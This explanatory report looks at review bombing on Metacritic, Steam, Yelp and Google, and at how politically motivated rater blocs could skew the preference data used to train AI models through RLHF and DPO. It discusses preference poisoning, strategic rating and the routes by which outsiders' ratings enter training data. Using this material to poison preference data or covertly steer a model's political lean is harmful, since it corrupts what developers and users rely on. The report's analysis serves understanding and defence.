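# Review bombing and the skewing of AI preference data by politically motivated raters

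## Ratings, preference data and the ways they can be skewed

Review bombing is a sudden surge of ratings from people who want to move a public score for reasons other than the quality of the thing they rate. The reason is often political, such as a film's subject or something its lead actor said in an interview. Films, video games, novels, restaurants and apps have all been targets, including the video game *The Last of Us Part II* in 2020 on Metacritic, a site that collects reviews.

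AI developers collect ratings too. People compare or grade a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. If enough raters share a political aim and rate accordingly, the model might come to lean their way, and people on the other side might try to reverse this with their own ratings. Whether either group could succeed depends a good deal on how the developer uses the ratings in training and who can submit them.

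### Review bombs and their neighbours

The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on the safety of online platforms, bases its definition of review bombing on ratings by non-users, meaning people who have not bought the product or used the service. Someone with a newly registered account is not necessarily a non-user, since a player may finish a game before opening an account to review it. For example, after only three screenings, *The Promise*, a 2016 film about the Armenian genocide, had more than 80,000 votes on the film site IMDb, many of them ones or tens out of ten. Hardly any of those voters can have seen it. Some of the tens were presumably counter-ratings, which people give to cancel a review bomb.

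Other rating patterns can look much like review bombing on a chart of daily ratings. A shop may pay for five-star reviews to climb the search results and make more money. The Integrity Institute associates inflated scores mostly with the businesses that profit from them, and floods of negative reviews with informal groups that have an ideological motive. Sock puppets, which are accounts that one person runs under different names, can be used for any motive. In February 2020 a single user registered at Metacritic with a string of new email addresses and lowered the score of the game *Kunai* from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day, to demonstrate that one person could do it. Ratings can also fall without a campaign because people are honestly disappointed, as when players marked down *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which came out full of bugs in 2014.

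Consumer protest is harder to separate. In 2008 buyers of the game *Spore* posted many bad reviews on Amazon, partly over its copy protection. They meant to lower the game's score, and a journalist described this as "review-bombing", one of the first uses of the term. But copy protection is part of the product, and a protest over a product's real defects falls outside the definition above even when the protesters act as a bloc, a group that coordinates its ratings towards one goal.

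Most platforms calculate an aggregate score by taking the mean of their ratings. Steam, a shop for computer games, asks reviewers only whether they recommend a game and shows the share who do, which is a mean of ones and zeros. A new rating moves a mean by its distance from the current value, divided by the new number of ratings. An extreme rating therefore moves the score further than a moderate one, and the score of a product with few ratings is easy to change. If its score was a plain mean, *Kunai*'s fall would have taken nearly four zeros for every earlier rating. Some reviews respond to critics or other reviewers rather than to the product (a meta-opinion), but their ratings count like any others because the text of a review doesn't affect the score.

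### From judgements to a trained model

Preference data are human judgements of AI answers that developers use in training. These judgements may be comparisons, grades, or thumbs up and down. People can often tell which of two answers, such as two poems, is better even if they couldn't write either. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the grades as a supplement.

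The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that already follows instructions, because the developer has trained it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a single number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

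$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Training uses the formula to estimate scores from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the difference that best fits their choices is about 1. If 20 more raters then all choose B, A's share drops to 73 out of 120, or 61%, and the best-fitting difference drops to 0.44.

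That example treats one pair on its own, but real reward models do not work pair by pair. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which replaces a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single score. The same network scores every answer to every question, so labels on one question also shift the scores of answers to similar questions. Review bombing one film doesn't change another film's rating, but skewed labels on answers about one immigration law may well affect how the model scores answers about the next.

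Once the reward model is in place, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Wang and colleagues use a version that measures how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average. The training makes the better-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty limits how far the language model can drift from its starting point. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method in *Best-of-Venom*. Their model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the one with the highest score. They were studying preference poisoning, in which someone adds or alters preference data so that the trained model serves the poisoner's goal.

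According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. If a bloc of raters captured one signal, the others would still counteract it, at least on questions where the signals reward different answers.

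In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score with the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write a given answer than it was before this training began. Each label for A over B then raises the probability of A relative to that of B. The data can carry the same skew as in RLHF, and the developer has no separate reward model to test for that skew before training the language model.

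### Who gets to rate

Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of this kind of training, and contracts with data vendors often restrict what a developer may publish. Public information is still enough to identify five ways outsiders' ratings can get into the data.

Paid annotation is the hardest to enter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA gathered about 40,000 comparisons through two vendors, which recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For specialised tasks, the vendors required a relevant degree, experience in software engineering or fluency in the language. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. NVIDIA then kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even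 those were more than two points apart. A vendor that manages its annotators this way can trace a label to a person. Anthropic took less care when it compared its early models. It hired workers through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and gave them only simple instructions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) notes that these workers had an implicit incentive to finish quickly.

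Volunteers built Open Assistant, a multilingual dataset from April 2023 whose licence allows commercial use. The NVIDIA team found that its quality controls were limited. Projects like this accept almost anyone who signs up, and the organisers may know little about volunteers beyond their accounts.

Anyone who uses the app can give a thumbs up or down. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to an update of ChatGPT in April 2025. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, either rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a similar rule for the chatbot Claude, with storage for up to five years. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects the user but makes it harder to notice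 afterwards that fifty ratings came from one account, unless another identifier stays attached.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is an open site where visitors compare AI models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the names. Voters can often work out the names beforehand. Visitors may vote as many times as they like, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry ranking to the votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before its rating stabilizes. The ranking is not used to train models, but under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that tests an unreleased model on the site receives conversation data to help improve it.

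Arena lets people explore the site without logging in, but with tighter limits on use. An account requires a Google login or a working email address. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* allows one account per person and forbids false, excessive, bad-faith or paid votes, but someone with several email addresses can open more than one account.

The last route is through votes on forums, where people may not know they are rating anything for an AI. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba took questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, drew two replies to each, and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, the Stack Exchange votes produced the best reward model, so they gathered about 15 million pairs from there and used the result in their in-house RLHF. Anthropic had already pre-trained preference models on Stack Exchange and Reddit data in 2021.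 Stanford NLP's public dataset *SHP* uses votes from 18 Reddit communities. Most cover subjects like baking or physics, but one is r/changemyview, where people debate their opinions, including political ones. Voting on Reddit requires only an account. Stack Exchange also requires reputation points, which users earn mainly when others vote up their posts. Its standard sites require 15 points to vote a post up and 125 to vote one down. The developer receives a net total per reply, with no record of who voted or how often the same people voted together, so when a bloc lifts one reply past another, the resulting label looks the same as any other.

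### Three raters, one label

A question about rent control might get two answers. Answer A lays out the arguments on both sides, answer B argues against rent control, and three people choose B.

Suppose a rater reads two responses, A and B, and finds B more useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts that some tasks may have no single correct preference; an answer that one user finds thorough can seem wordy to another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds, citing earlier work on annotators, that differences between labels often follow a pattern and are not just noise. If few other raters share this rater's view, the rater belongs to a sincere minority, whose ratings can look like those of a bloc.

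Another rater thinks A is the better answer but chooses B to make the model argue against rent control. This is strategic rating, which *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Each rater has a true reward function, which measures how much they value each possible answer. An honest rater's choices follow that function through the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic rater's choices follow a different function, picked so that the trained model will score better on the true one.

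The remaining rater read neither answer and clicked to get to the next task. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports noise above 20% in many preference datasets, though carelessness may not explain all of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to point out that people also answer without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. It proposes finding such answers by asking the same question again weeks later, or with the wording or order changed. In that study, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But a consistency test doesn't help against strategic raters, who have a fixed aim and can give the same answer every time.

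In the earlier example, 20 newcomers who all chose B cut the score difference from about 1 to 0.44, and that figure is the same whether they were sincere or strategic. If they had clicked at random and split evenly, the difference would have been 0.81. Random clicking mostly weakens the measured preference, whereas enough raters choosing the same answer can reverse it. Careless raters can also skew the results in one direction, for instance when they hurry and favour whichever answer is longer.

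Review sites can check whether a rater has used the product. Steam, for example, accepts reviews only from people who own the game. This check has no exact equivalent for comparisons of AI answers, because the rater has both answers on the screen and doesn't need to buy anything. The closest equivalent to a non-user is a rater who did not read the answers, or who read two answers about tenancy law without knowing enough to judge either. Both are matters of degree, and the evidence for them is indirect, such as a very quick click or a written reason that does not fit the text. Someone who gives a thumbs down in an app has used the product, but may have staged the conversation to get an answer they could mark down. Arena's visitors also write their own prompts, so a bloc there could choose its topic and put the same question about abortion to one pair of models after another.

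## The review bombing of The Last of Us Part II

*The Last of Us Part II* is a violent horror game that Sony released on 19 June 2020. In the first game, Joel protects a girl named Ellie, who becomes like a daughter to him. In the sequel, a new character, Abby, kills Joel because he killed her father, and the player controls Ellie and Abby in turn. Ellie has a relationship with a woman, and Abby is built like a bodybuilder. The trailers revealed some of this, and videos that leaked in late April revealed much more of the plot. Some players resented losing Joel. Others saw the two heroines and the lesbian romance as feminist politics that did not belong in a horror game. Some of the hostility came from supporters of GamerGate, a movement that accuses games journalists of bias.

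Metacritic gives each game a score out of 100 that summarises professional reviews, and a User Score, which is the mean of registered users' ratings from 0 to 10. A typical User Score is about 7. The games news site Kotaku reported that The Last of Us Part II had more than 5,000 user reviews half a day after release. Its User Score fell as low as 3.4 before rising and settling at about 5.7 by the end of July.

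Journalists reported that opponents of the game had organised before its release. In *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) repeat these reports and name the anonymous forum 4chan as a likely meeting place. Their own evidence comes from the reviews, and they did not observe any planning.

### The reviews and the accounts behind them

On 1 August 2020 the researchers collected 65,466 reviews of the game from Metacritic, each with a username, a date, a score and a text. The reviews were in more than 20 languages. The mean score was 5.0 in English, 7.3 in Portuguese and 8.3 in Italian, though only 340 people wrote in Italian. The rest of the analysis uses the 51,120 reviews in English. In January 2021 the researchers revisited the accounts that had posted these and counted what else each person had reviewed. *Review bombing* (Cantone, Tomaselli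 and Mazzeo, 2024), the version published in *Quality & Quantity*, reports the same main findings from the same English reviews.

Metacritic also lets people give a score without writing a review, and outsiders cannot see who gave which score. The written reviews in all languages average about 5.3. The User Score, which also counts scores without reviews, is 5.7, so people who left only a score presumably rated the game slightly higher on average.

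Cantone and colleagues looked for fake reviews by checking for signs of haste. Metacritic requires at least 75 characters of text, and someone who posts from many accounts may copy or pad a review to reach that length. They flagged a review if the username was all digits, if the name or the text closely resembled another, if a word appeared three times in a row, or if a single character repeated more than three times. They found 1,722 such reviews, or 3.4%. These reviews had a mean score of 4.0, and deleting them all would have raised the overall mean by only 0.04.

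These cues are rough, since an honest but angry customer may well write "horrible horrible horrible", while a carefully written fake goes undetected. Metacritic may also have deleted the crudest fakes before August. Anyone running dozens of accounts could save effort by leaving scores without text, which the search could not cover. The low count is decent evidence against a large, clumsy operation in the written reviews, but not against a careful one.

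An unusually large share of the game's reviewers had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic. Among English reviewers, the share was 79% by January 2021. Tomaselli, Cantone and Mazzeo (2022), in *Review Bomb*, counted again in April 2021 with a larger set of reviews and found 69%. For comparison, Cantone and Tomaselli (2024), in *A network-based matching design for text mining of controversial online reviews*, collected about 1.55 million reviews of 40,665 films, albums, series and games. Most people on the site write only one review, but regular users write so many that one-time reviewers make up only about 21% of the reviewers of an ordinary item with more than 65 reviews. For the most divisive items, the figure is 34%.

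Reviewers with no other review on Metacritic gave the game slightly higher scores than everyone else, with a mean of 5.15 against 4.63. Their scores should have been lower than everyone else's if the review bombers had relied on throwaway accounts more than their opponents did. A one-time reviewer may be a sock puppet, but may also be a player who cared about no other game. Had Metacritic ignored one-time reviewers, the mean of the English reviews would have dropped from 5.0 to 4.6.

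### A negative wave, then a positive one

About 70% of the English reviewers gave the game 0, 1 or 10. For each score, the table shows the number of reviewers, the median number of different words in their reviews, and the share of them who had reviewed anything else.

| Score | Reviews | Different words (median) | Had other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,969 | 27 | 20% |
| 1 | 4,923 | 33 | 23% |
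| 2 | 2,769 | 48 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,391 | 57 | 27% |
| 4 | 1,950 | 71 | 30% |
| 5 | 1,234 | 68 | 31% |
| 6 | 885 | 87 | 33% |
| 7 | 822 | 70 | 34% |
| 8 | 1,660 | 64 | 22% |
| 9 | 3,399 | 53 | 18% |
| 10 | 17,118 | 33 | 16% |

The low scores came first, mostly within four to six days of release. When the User Score was 3.5, more than 20,000 of about 31,000 reviews were negative, according to Kotaku. High scores arrived more slowly and dominated from late June. Cantone and colleagues' breakdown by period works out to a mean of 3.7 for the first four days and 6.5 from 28 June onwards.

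In some of the later positive reviews, the researchers found people who openly admitted to rating strategically, giving the game a 10 to balance out the bombers' scores. A few of them wrote that it did not deserve a 10 on its technical merits. The researchers did not count the reviewers who admitted to strategic rating, so the size of the group is unknown.

Tomaselli and colleagues suggest that the two sides escalated in response to each other. Someone who would have given the game an 8 gives it a 10 to restore justice, the bombers respond with more zeros, and this continues until one side gives up. A player who found the game mediocre might also give it a 0 out of sympathy with the bombers. This could plausibly explain why so few people chose a middle score, especially since extreme scores move the mean the furthest. But the researchers could not test this explanation because nobody had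 recorded what these people thought of the game before they rated it.

Whether people voted affected the mean score more than whether they exaggerated. If all 17,118 people who gave the game a 10 had given it an 8, the English mean would have been 4.4 rather than 5.0. If none of them had voted, it would have been 2.5.

The counter-raters could also see the User Score they were trying to raise, because Metacritic displays it to everyone. People who rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down see no running total, so volunteers who suspected that a group was skewing those ratings would have to guess which way to correct them and by how much.

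The two camps had opposite aims but look much the same in the table. People who gave a 0 or a 10 wrote short reviews and mostly had reviewed nothing else on the site, while those who gave a 6 or a 7 wrote longer reviews and were about twice as likely to have reviewed something else. (The word counts measure how varied a review's vocabulary was.) A site that gave less weight to short reviews from new accounts would therefore have reduced the influence of both camps, and of many sincere fans.

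### What people wrote about

To see what people were arguing about, Cantone and colleagues drew up four lists of words. They started each list with obvious terms, set aside the reviews that contained any of them, and searched the 2,000 most frequent words in the remaining reviews for related terms. They repeated this until they found no new ones. The political list includes "agenda", "propaganda" and "woke". The LGBTQ list includes neutral terms and slurs, as well as "hulk", an insult aimed at muscular women like Abby. The list for meta-opinions, in which people respond to critics or other reviewers, includes words like "hater", "troll" and "journalist". The technical list covers graphics, music and gameplay, but also the plot and the characters' names. They gave a review a list's label if it contained at least one word from the list, and many reviews received several labels.

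| Theme | Reviews | Mean score | Gave 10 | Gave 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
| LGBTQ | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
| Meta-opinion | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Technical | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

Meta-opinions, or opinions about other reviewers, were nearly three times as common as political remarks, and reviews containing them were the only group in which 10s outnumbered 0s and 1s. Opponents of the game accused professional critics of dishonesty, and its defenders accused the bombers of spreading falsehoods. The researchers conclude that the counter-raters were motivated more by annoyance with other raters than by the game's politics.

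The count of 20,060 is probably too high, though. The list contains the stem "scor", along with "comment", "user" and "critic", so it also matches reviews that say "my score is 8" or praise the game's musical score. Most of the political words are less likely to appear in reviews that aren't about politics, so some of the gap between the two counts may come from the choice of words in each list.

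The later work by Cantone and Tomaselli gives firmer support because it has a comparison group. They picked out the 218 most divisive items on Metacritic, those with large shares of both 0s and 10s. They paired each with a less divisive item of the same type, with a similar average score, a similar number of reviews and, as far as possible, similar reviewers. Then they looked for words that appeared in a larger share of the divisive item's reviews. "Haters" ranked first and "bomb" second, with "troll" and "fake" also in the top five. Some reviewers may have used "bomb" literally, since 136 of the 218 items are video games, but the other words are hard to explain that way. The researchers left out *The Last of Us Part II* because, with 78,219 reviews by then, it was too extreme to match well, so the results show that people argue about other raters on many other divisive items. The comparison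 cannot establish whether these arguments cause the divided scores or result from them.

The shares in the table imply that about a fifth of the people who gave a 0 or 1 used at least one word from the political list, compared with about 6% of those who gave a 10. The journal version calls the bombers conservative and the counter-raters progressive. That fits the reviews that mention politics, but for most reviewers it is an inference. Cantone and colleagues reply that people can hide a political motive behind complaints about the gameplay, and that nearly two thirds of the reviews with technical words still gave an extreme score.

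They also noticed that reviewers more often justified the lowest scores with purely technical arguments in the later weeks. Perhaps the bombers had realised that open hostility to gay characters was backfiring and changed their stated reasons. The same shift would appear if the political protesters had left and the remaining critics had finished the game and disliked it.

Timing may also explain part of the positive wave. A playthrough takes roughly 15 to 30 hours, according to Tomaselli and colleagues, so people who wanted to finish the game before rating it often needed several days. The mean score of reviews with only technical words rose from 3.5 in the first four days to 6.1 from 28 June on. Reviews with both technical words and meta-opinions rose by nearly the same amount, from 5.0 to 7.4. If counter-rating alone had lifted the later scores, the rise should have been steepest among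 reviews that mention other raters. Either many counter-raters didn't mention their motive, or much of the second wave came from players who liked the game.

### Looking for the real score

With so many suspect ratings, it is tempting to delete them and see what remains. The starting point is the mean of all the English reviews:

$$\frac{0 \times 13{,}969 + 1 \times 4{,}923 + \dots + 10 \times 17{,}118}{51{,}120} = \frac{257{,}719}{51{,}120} \approx 5.0$$

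The mean score depends on which reviews someone attributes to a campaign and removes. It is 2.5 without the 10s and 7.8 without the 0s and 1s. Removing all three scores leaves 15,110 reviews with a mean of 5.4.

Each of these deletions assumes that everyone who gave the deleted score was insincere, which is false. Several professional critics gave the game full marks, and ordinary players can love a game just as much. Others sincerely hated it, some because Joel dies early and brutally. Even without a campaign, online ratings tend to cluster at the ends of the scale because people with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews. *The Last of Us Part II* had more extreme scores than usual, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones were the extra ones.

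Leaving out both camps does not make 5.4 a fair compromise. The people who gave scores from 2 to 9 are not a neutral sample of players either, since a protester can easily choose a 2. The figure is close to the original mean only because the camps were nearly equal in size, with 18,892 people at the bottom and 17,118 at the top.

The median is no better than the mean here. It is 4, a score that fewer than 4% of reviewers gave, because the middle of the ranking falls among the few scores between the two camps. If another 885 people had given a 10, the median would have risen to 5, while the mean would have risen by less than 0.1.

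Professional critics liked the game far more than users did. Tomaselli and colleagues give the critics' Metacritic score as 97 out of 100, Kotaku reported 95 shortly after release, and it now stands at 93. Cantone and Tomaselli found that users and critics across the whole site differ on average by only 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, though single items can be much further apart. The gap here was more than three and a half points, which suggests that something other than the game's craft was driving many of the user ratings. The gap does not show that 9.3 is the correct score, because critics are not a sample of players and some of the user reviewers were protesting against the critics' judgement.

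Buyers on Amazon, which can check whether a reviewer bought the product, also gave the game very high ratings, according to Tomaselli and colleagues. These ratings come closest to a score that excludes non-users. But people who had read the leaks and hated the plot were unlikely to buy the game, so Amazon's buyers were probably more favorable to it than the general public. The researchers decline to estimate how far the bombing distorted the User Score and argue that such a figure would mislead. The bombing began on the day of release, when many people had already made up their minds from the trailers, so there is no earlier, unaffected score for comparison.

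### Who had played the game?

None of the researchers observed whether reviewers had played the game. Metacritic does not require proof that a reviewer has bought or played a game, so calling the bombers non-users is an inference from when they posted. Thousands of people posted reviews within hours of the release of a game that takes 15 hours or more, so few of them can have finished it. Some may have played the opening and stopped, or watched someone else play. Timing doesn't help with the 59% of reviews that appeared after the first four days, because anyone could have finished the game by then. Some of the counter-raters may also have been defending a game they had never played.

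The review dates are also too coarse to show who was reacting to whom. Metacritic gives only the day, and a large share of the reviews were posted in the first four days.

Cantone and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one case without a controlled comparison and cannot claim that every review bomb provokes a counter-wave. Conditions for a counter-wave were also unusually favourable in this case. The game was famous and became the most reviewed item on the site, and the press covered the bombing. A small restaurant or a minor app is much less likely to attract thousands of defenders.

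### Protest or disinformation

In *The Polarising Effect of Review Bombing*, an early version of their work, Cantone and Mazzeo (2021) called a review bomb a massive attack and allowed that it could count as online misinformation. In later versions, they argue that this is the wrong way to describe what happened.

The argument rests partly on the small number of fakes and partly on a distinction between judgements of fact, such as whether the graphics are good, and judgements of value, such as whether the story is immoral. A person who gives a game 0 because it offends their morals may be unfair, but is not necessarily stating anything false. Review sites invite people to share opinions like this, then present the average as an objective measure of quality. The researchers see the basic problem as a conflict between what the site's operators want from users and what many users want from the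 site.

They also think deleting moral judgements would work badly. It would confirm the suspicion that the site takes sides, and would probably come after the press had reported the bombing. It would also remove some of the most thoughtful reviews. Positive reviews that touched on all four themes used a median of 188 different words, compared with 30 for those that touched only on technical themes. Bombers could also avoid deletion by adding a line about the graphics.

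This argument is persuasive about the text of the reviews, since most reviewers seem to have meant what they wrote, but less so about the scores. A visitor who sees a User Score of 3.4 will take it as a measure of how much players enjoyed the game, but many of the people who scored it had not had time to finish it. A reviewer who writes that the game does not deserve a 10 and then gives it one has been honest in the text, but only the 10 counts toward the User Score. Preference data would have the same problem if raters explained their motives in a comment and the developer trained only on their choices.

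Cantone and colleagues propose that, instead of deleting reviews, sites should let users rate a game before its release and again afterwards, and keep both ratings. A site could then compare what each person expected with what they thought later. Fake accounts would also be harder to hide, because a rush of registrations is normal just after a big release but would look suspicious some weeks before. Metacritic did the opposite and now makes users wait after a release before they can post, for 36 hours according to press reports or 48 according to Tomaselli and colleagues. If users could rate a game before release, it would at least be clear that nobody had played it. But opponents who had seen the trailers could also gather on the site earlier, and the site would still have to decide which of the two ratings to use in the headline score.

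Their other proposal is a kind of jury, in which experienced users could volunteer to judge other people's reviews. Their verdicts would determine how much weight each review carries. The site would choose which reviews each juror sees, so that nobody could target one side of a dispute. The jury is meant to let people respond to other raters without adding another 0 or 10 to the score.

No one has tested either proposal, and the study's figures give some reason to doubt the jury. Roughly 63% of reviewers with a history on the site gave the game a 0, 1 or 10, compared with 72% of one-time reviewers, and the established reviewers' mean score was lower. If the jurors share a political leaning, the weighted score will reflect it. Jurors also need a text to judge, and a thumbs down on a chatbot's answer may come without a written reason.

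## Other review bombs, from restaurants to the ChatGPT app

*The Last of Us Part II* was an extreme case, on a site where anyone with an account can rate a game without playing it. Some other sites require raters to own the product. Some raters live near the business they are rating. Many are angry about something a company or its owner did and have no complaint about the product itself. These differences affect who takes part and whether anyone posts opposing ratings.

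### Films and television

Schuff, Mudambi and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Review Bombing Phenomenon in Movies and Television*, also used Metacritic but looked at films and series. They compared titles that had been review bombed with a paired set that had not, using 3,232 reviews. Critics and users disagreed more about the bombed titles, and the reviews were more polarised, with negative reviews more dominant. There were also signs that the reviewers had acted collectively.

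As evidence for the last of these, the researchers cite the reviews' wording. Reviews of bombed titles were 20% shorter and contained 83% more negative emotion, 25% more anger and 130% more controversial words. They call this collective trolling. But thousands of viewers who read the same article about a casting decision may all write short, furious reviews without having been in contact. The study is good evidence that bombed titles draw a recognisable kind of review, but weaker evidence that blocs are responsible.

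The other markers can also have innocent causes. Critics may admire a slow film that audiences find dull, and a crude comedy may split its viewers without any campaign. The comparison with paired titles makes such explanations less likely for the group as a whole, but it cannot rule them out for any single film.

Bombed films and series had a surplus of negative reviews, unlike *The Last of Us Part II*, whose English reviewers split almost evenly between the bottom two scores and the top one. If that surplus remained when the researchers collected the reviews, counter-raters had not posted enough positive reviews to offset it.

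Political quarrels are common across Metacritic. Reviewers of the site's 218 most divisive items wrote unusually often about politics and morality, sexuality, and commercial brands, and many of the political words concerned controversies in the United States. Cantone and Tomaselli (2023) reported this in *A network-based matching design for text mining of hyper-polarised online reviews*, an earlier version of their study of these items.

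### Raters who own the product

Schuff and Mudambi returned to the subject in a July 2026 commentary for *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026), they say review bombs often come from people who have never experienced the product, such as those who attack a film's casting before its release. That may be true of sites open to everyone, but on Steam only people who own a game can review it, and they still review-bomb games.

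For *Defusing the Bomb*, Ribeiro (2026) collected 103 million Steam reviews. Steam labels a period "off-topic" when its staff decide that a surge of reviews has little to do with whether future buyers would enjoy the game. Ribeiro found 118 games with this label, read the reviews from each period, and kept 89. The rejected cases included 16 surges of mostly positive reviews and seven of ordinary complaints about the game. One game that Steam had labelled had only six reviews in total.

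The remaining 89 episodes contain 292,916 reviews. These reviewers had typically played the game for about 125 hours, compared with about 100 for other reviewers. Only about 10% took part in more than one episode, so a list of past participants would have missed most of the people in the next episode.

These figures cover everyone who posted during an episode, including counter-raters and players who happened to write a review that week. About 43% of the reviews were positive. Most episodes also began more than a year after the game's release, so owners had had longer to play, which may explain the extra 25 hours. But most participants were evidently experienced players, because the median would be close to zero if nearly all the negative reviews had come from people who had barely played.

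Many of the review bombs were political. The number of episodes rose from 11 in 2021 to 38 in 2022, when several developers took public positions on the war in Ukraine and some players objected. Chinese players attacked strategy games over the way they drew China's territory. Players of the cooking game *Feed the Cups* protested against sexist remarks by its developer. Some players of *Killing Floor* complained from the political right because its publisher had parted with a chief executive who supported an anti-abortion law in Texas.

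The political share of the reviews is hard to estimate. About three quarters of the negative reviews that Ribeiro could sort by topic used the language of fraud and refunds. One player of *Euro Truck Simulator 2* asked for a refund because of the developer's politics, and counting such a review as a commercial complaint would miss its political motive. But about a third of all the reviews came from a single dispute in *War Thunder*, over changes that made some items very hard to get without paying. Those changes were part of the product, so much of that episode was consumer protest. The dissertation describes angry owners in general better than it describes political blocs.

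As with Steam's reviews, only people who use a chatbot can give it a thumbs up or down. This keeps strangers out, but Steam's experience suggests that plenty of political anger comes from genuine users.

### Two pizzerias

The geographer Will Payne studied where political raters live. Rutgers University's *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* describes how he used news reports to find American businesses caught up in political controversies between 2004 and 2021, then gathered tens of thousands of reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Yelp shows the home town each reviewer has entered and leaves a public trace of the reviews it removes, so Payne could examine both. He studied two restaurants closely.

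Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington, D.C., was the target of Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory that spread during the 2016 election. The reviews that followed were mostly negative, and most of the reviewers lived on the West Coast. Yelp removed 283 reviews, 229 of which gave one star. This resembles the usual idea of a review bomb, in which people attack a business they have never visited.

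The Red Hen restaurant was an even plainer case of review bombing. After its co-owner asked the White House press secretary Sarah Sanders to leave in June 2018, its Yelp page went from fewer than 100 reviews to 15,000, according to Axios' *The big picture* (2018). Many people also gave poor reviews to unrelated restaurants elsewhere called the Red Hen, without checking which restaurant they were rating.

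Payne's other case was Pi Pizzeria in St. Louis, whose owner, Chris Sommers, publicly backed the Black Lives Matter movement in 2017. Supporters of the police harassed Sommers online and in person. Most of the people who reviewed the restaurant during the dispute came from the St. Louis area, and they were evenly divided between his supporters and opponents. Yelp's software and human moderators still responded much as they had for Comet Ping Pong, removing 588 reviews, most of them supportive.

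The supportive reviews averaged close to four stars, as did the reviews Yelp kept, so removing them would have changed the restaurant's score very little. The main loss was the text, in which local people had thanked Sommers for standing with them when they marched against police violence. Yelp allows political remarks only alongside an account of a customer's visit. Payne considers the supportive reviews legitimate and thinks Yelp went too far.

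Payne acknowledges that reviewers may have entered a false location or moved since they joined. An address in St. Louis also doesn't show that someone had eaten at Pi Pizzeria. Some of the supporters may have been counter-raters who knew the restaurant only from the news. Two restaurants are too few to show how common each pattern is, but the Pi Pizzeria case shows that a site cannot assume every political rater is an outsider.

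An AI developer who made that assumption would be even less likely to notice the mistake. Payne could use home towns because a restaurant mostly serves people nearby, but a chatbot has users everywhere. Political judgement is also part of what the developer wants on some questions. A person who marks down an answer about a protest march may belong to a bloc, or may have been on the march and know that the answer is wrong. A developer who discarded every politically slanted label would lose the marcher's rating along with the bloc's, as well as the ratings of any sincere minority on the subject.

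### Campaign venues in Ohio

Payne found that Google, unlike Yelp, rarely removes political reviews of local businesses. Comet Ping Pong still has dozens of Google reviews that refer to Pizzagate. In October 2026, Google's reviews became part of the campaign for governor of Ohio.

Newsweek's *Ohio venues cancel Vivek Ramaswamy events as backlash grows* (2026) reported on 26 October that several businesses had received a wave of one-star Google reviews after hosting Republican events that weekend. They included The Local Bar Strongsville, Izzy's in Monroe and Kick-N-Ax in Zanesville. Some reviews included photographs of Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate, at the venues. He had drawn criticism from both parties for an advert in which the estranged mother of Amy Acton, his Democratic opponent, called her daughter a liar.

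Two other places had pulled out of hosting events, though the reviews may not have been the reason. The Old Dog Ale House & Brewery in Delaware, Ohio, cancelled its event on the Friday, before the weekend in question. Elliot's Wood Fired Kitchen in Newark announced its decision in a Facebook comment, and Newsweek gives no reason for it.

Newsweek also doesn't report how many reviews there were or anything about who wrote them. The photographs do not help much, since a reviewer could have taken one at the event or copied it from social media. Later research may not be able to recover this information either, because Google's reviews of local businesses don't show where the reviewer lives, and Google can remove them without leaving the public trace that Yelp leaves.

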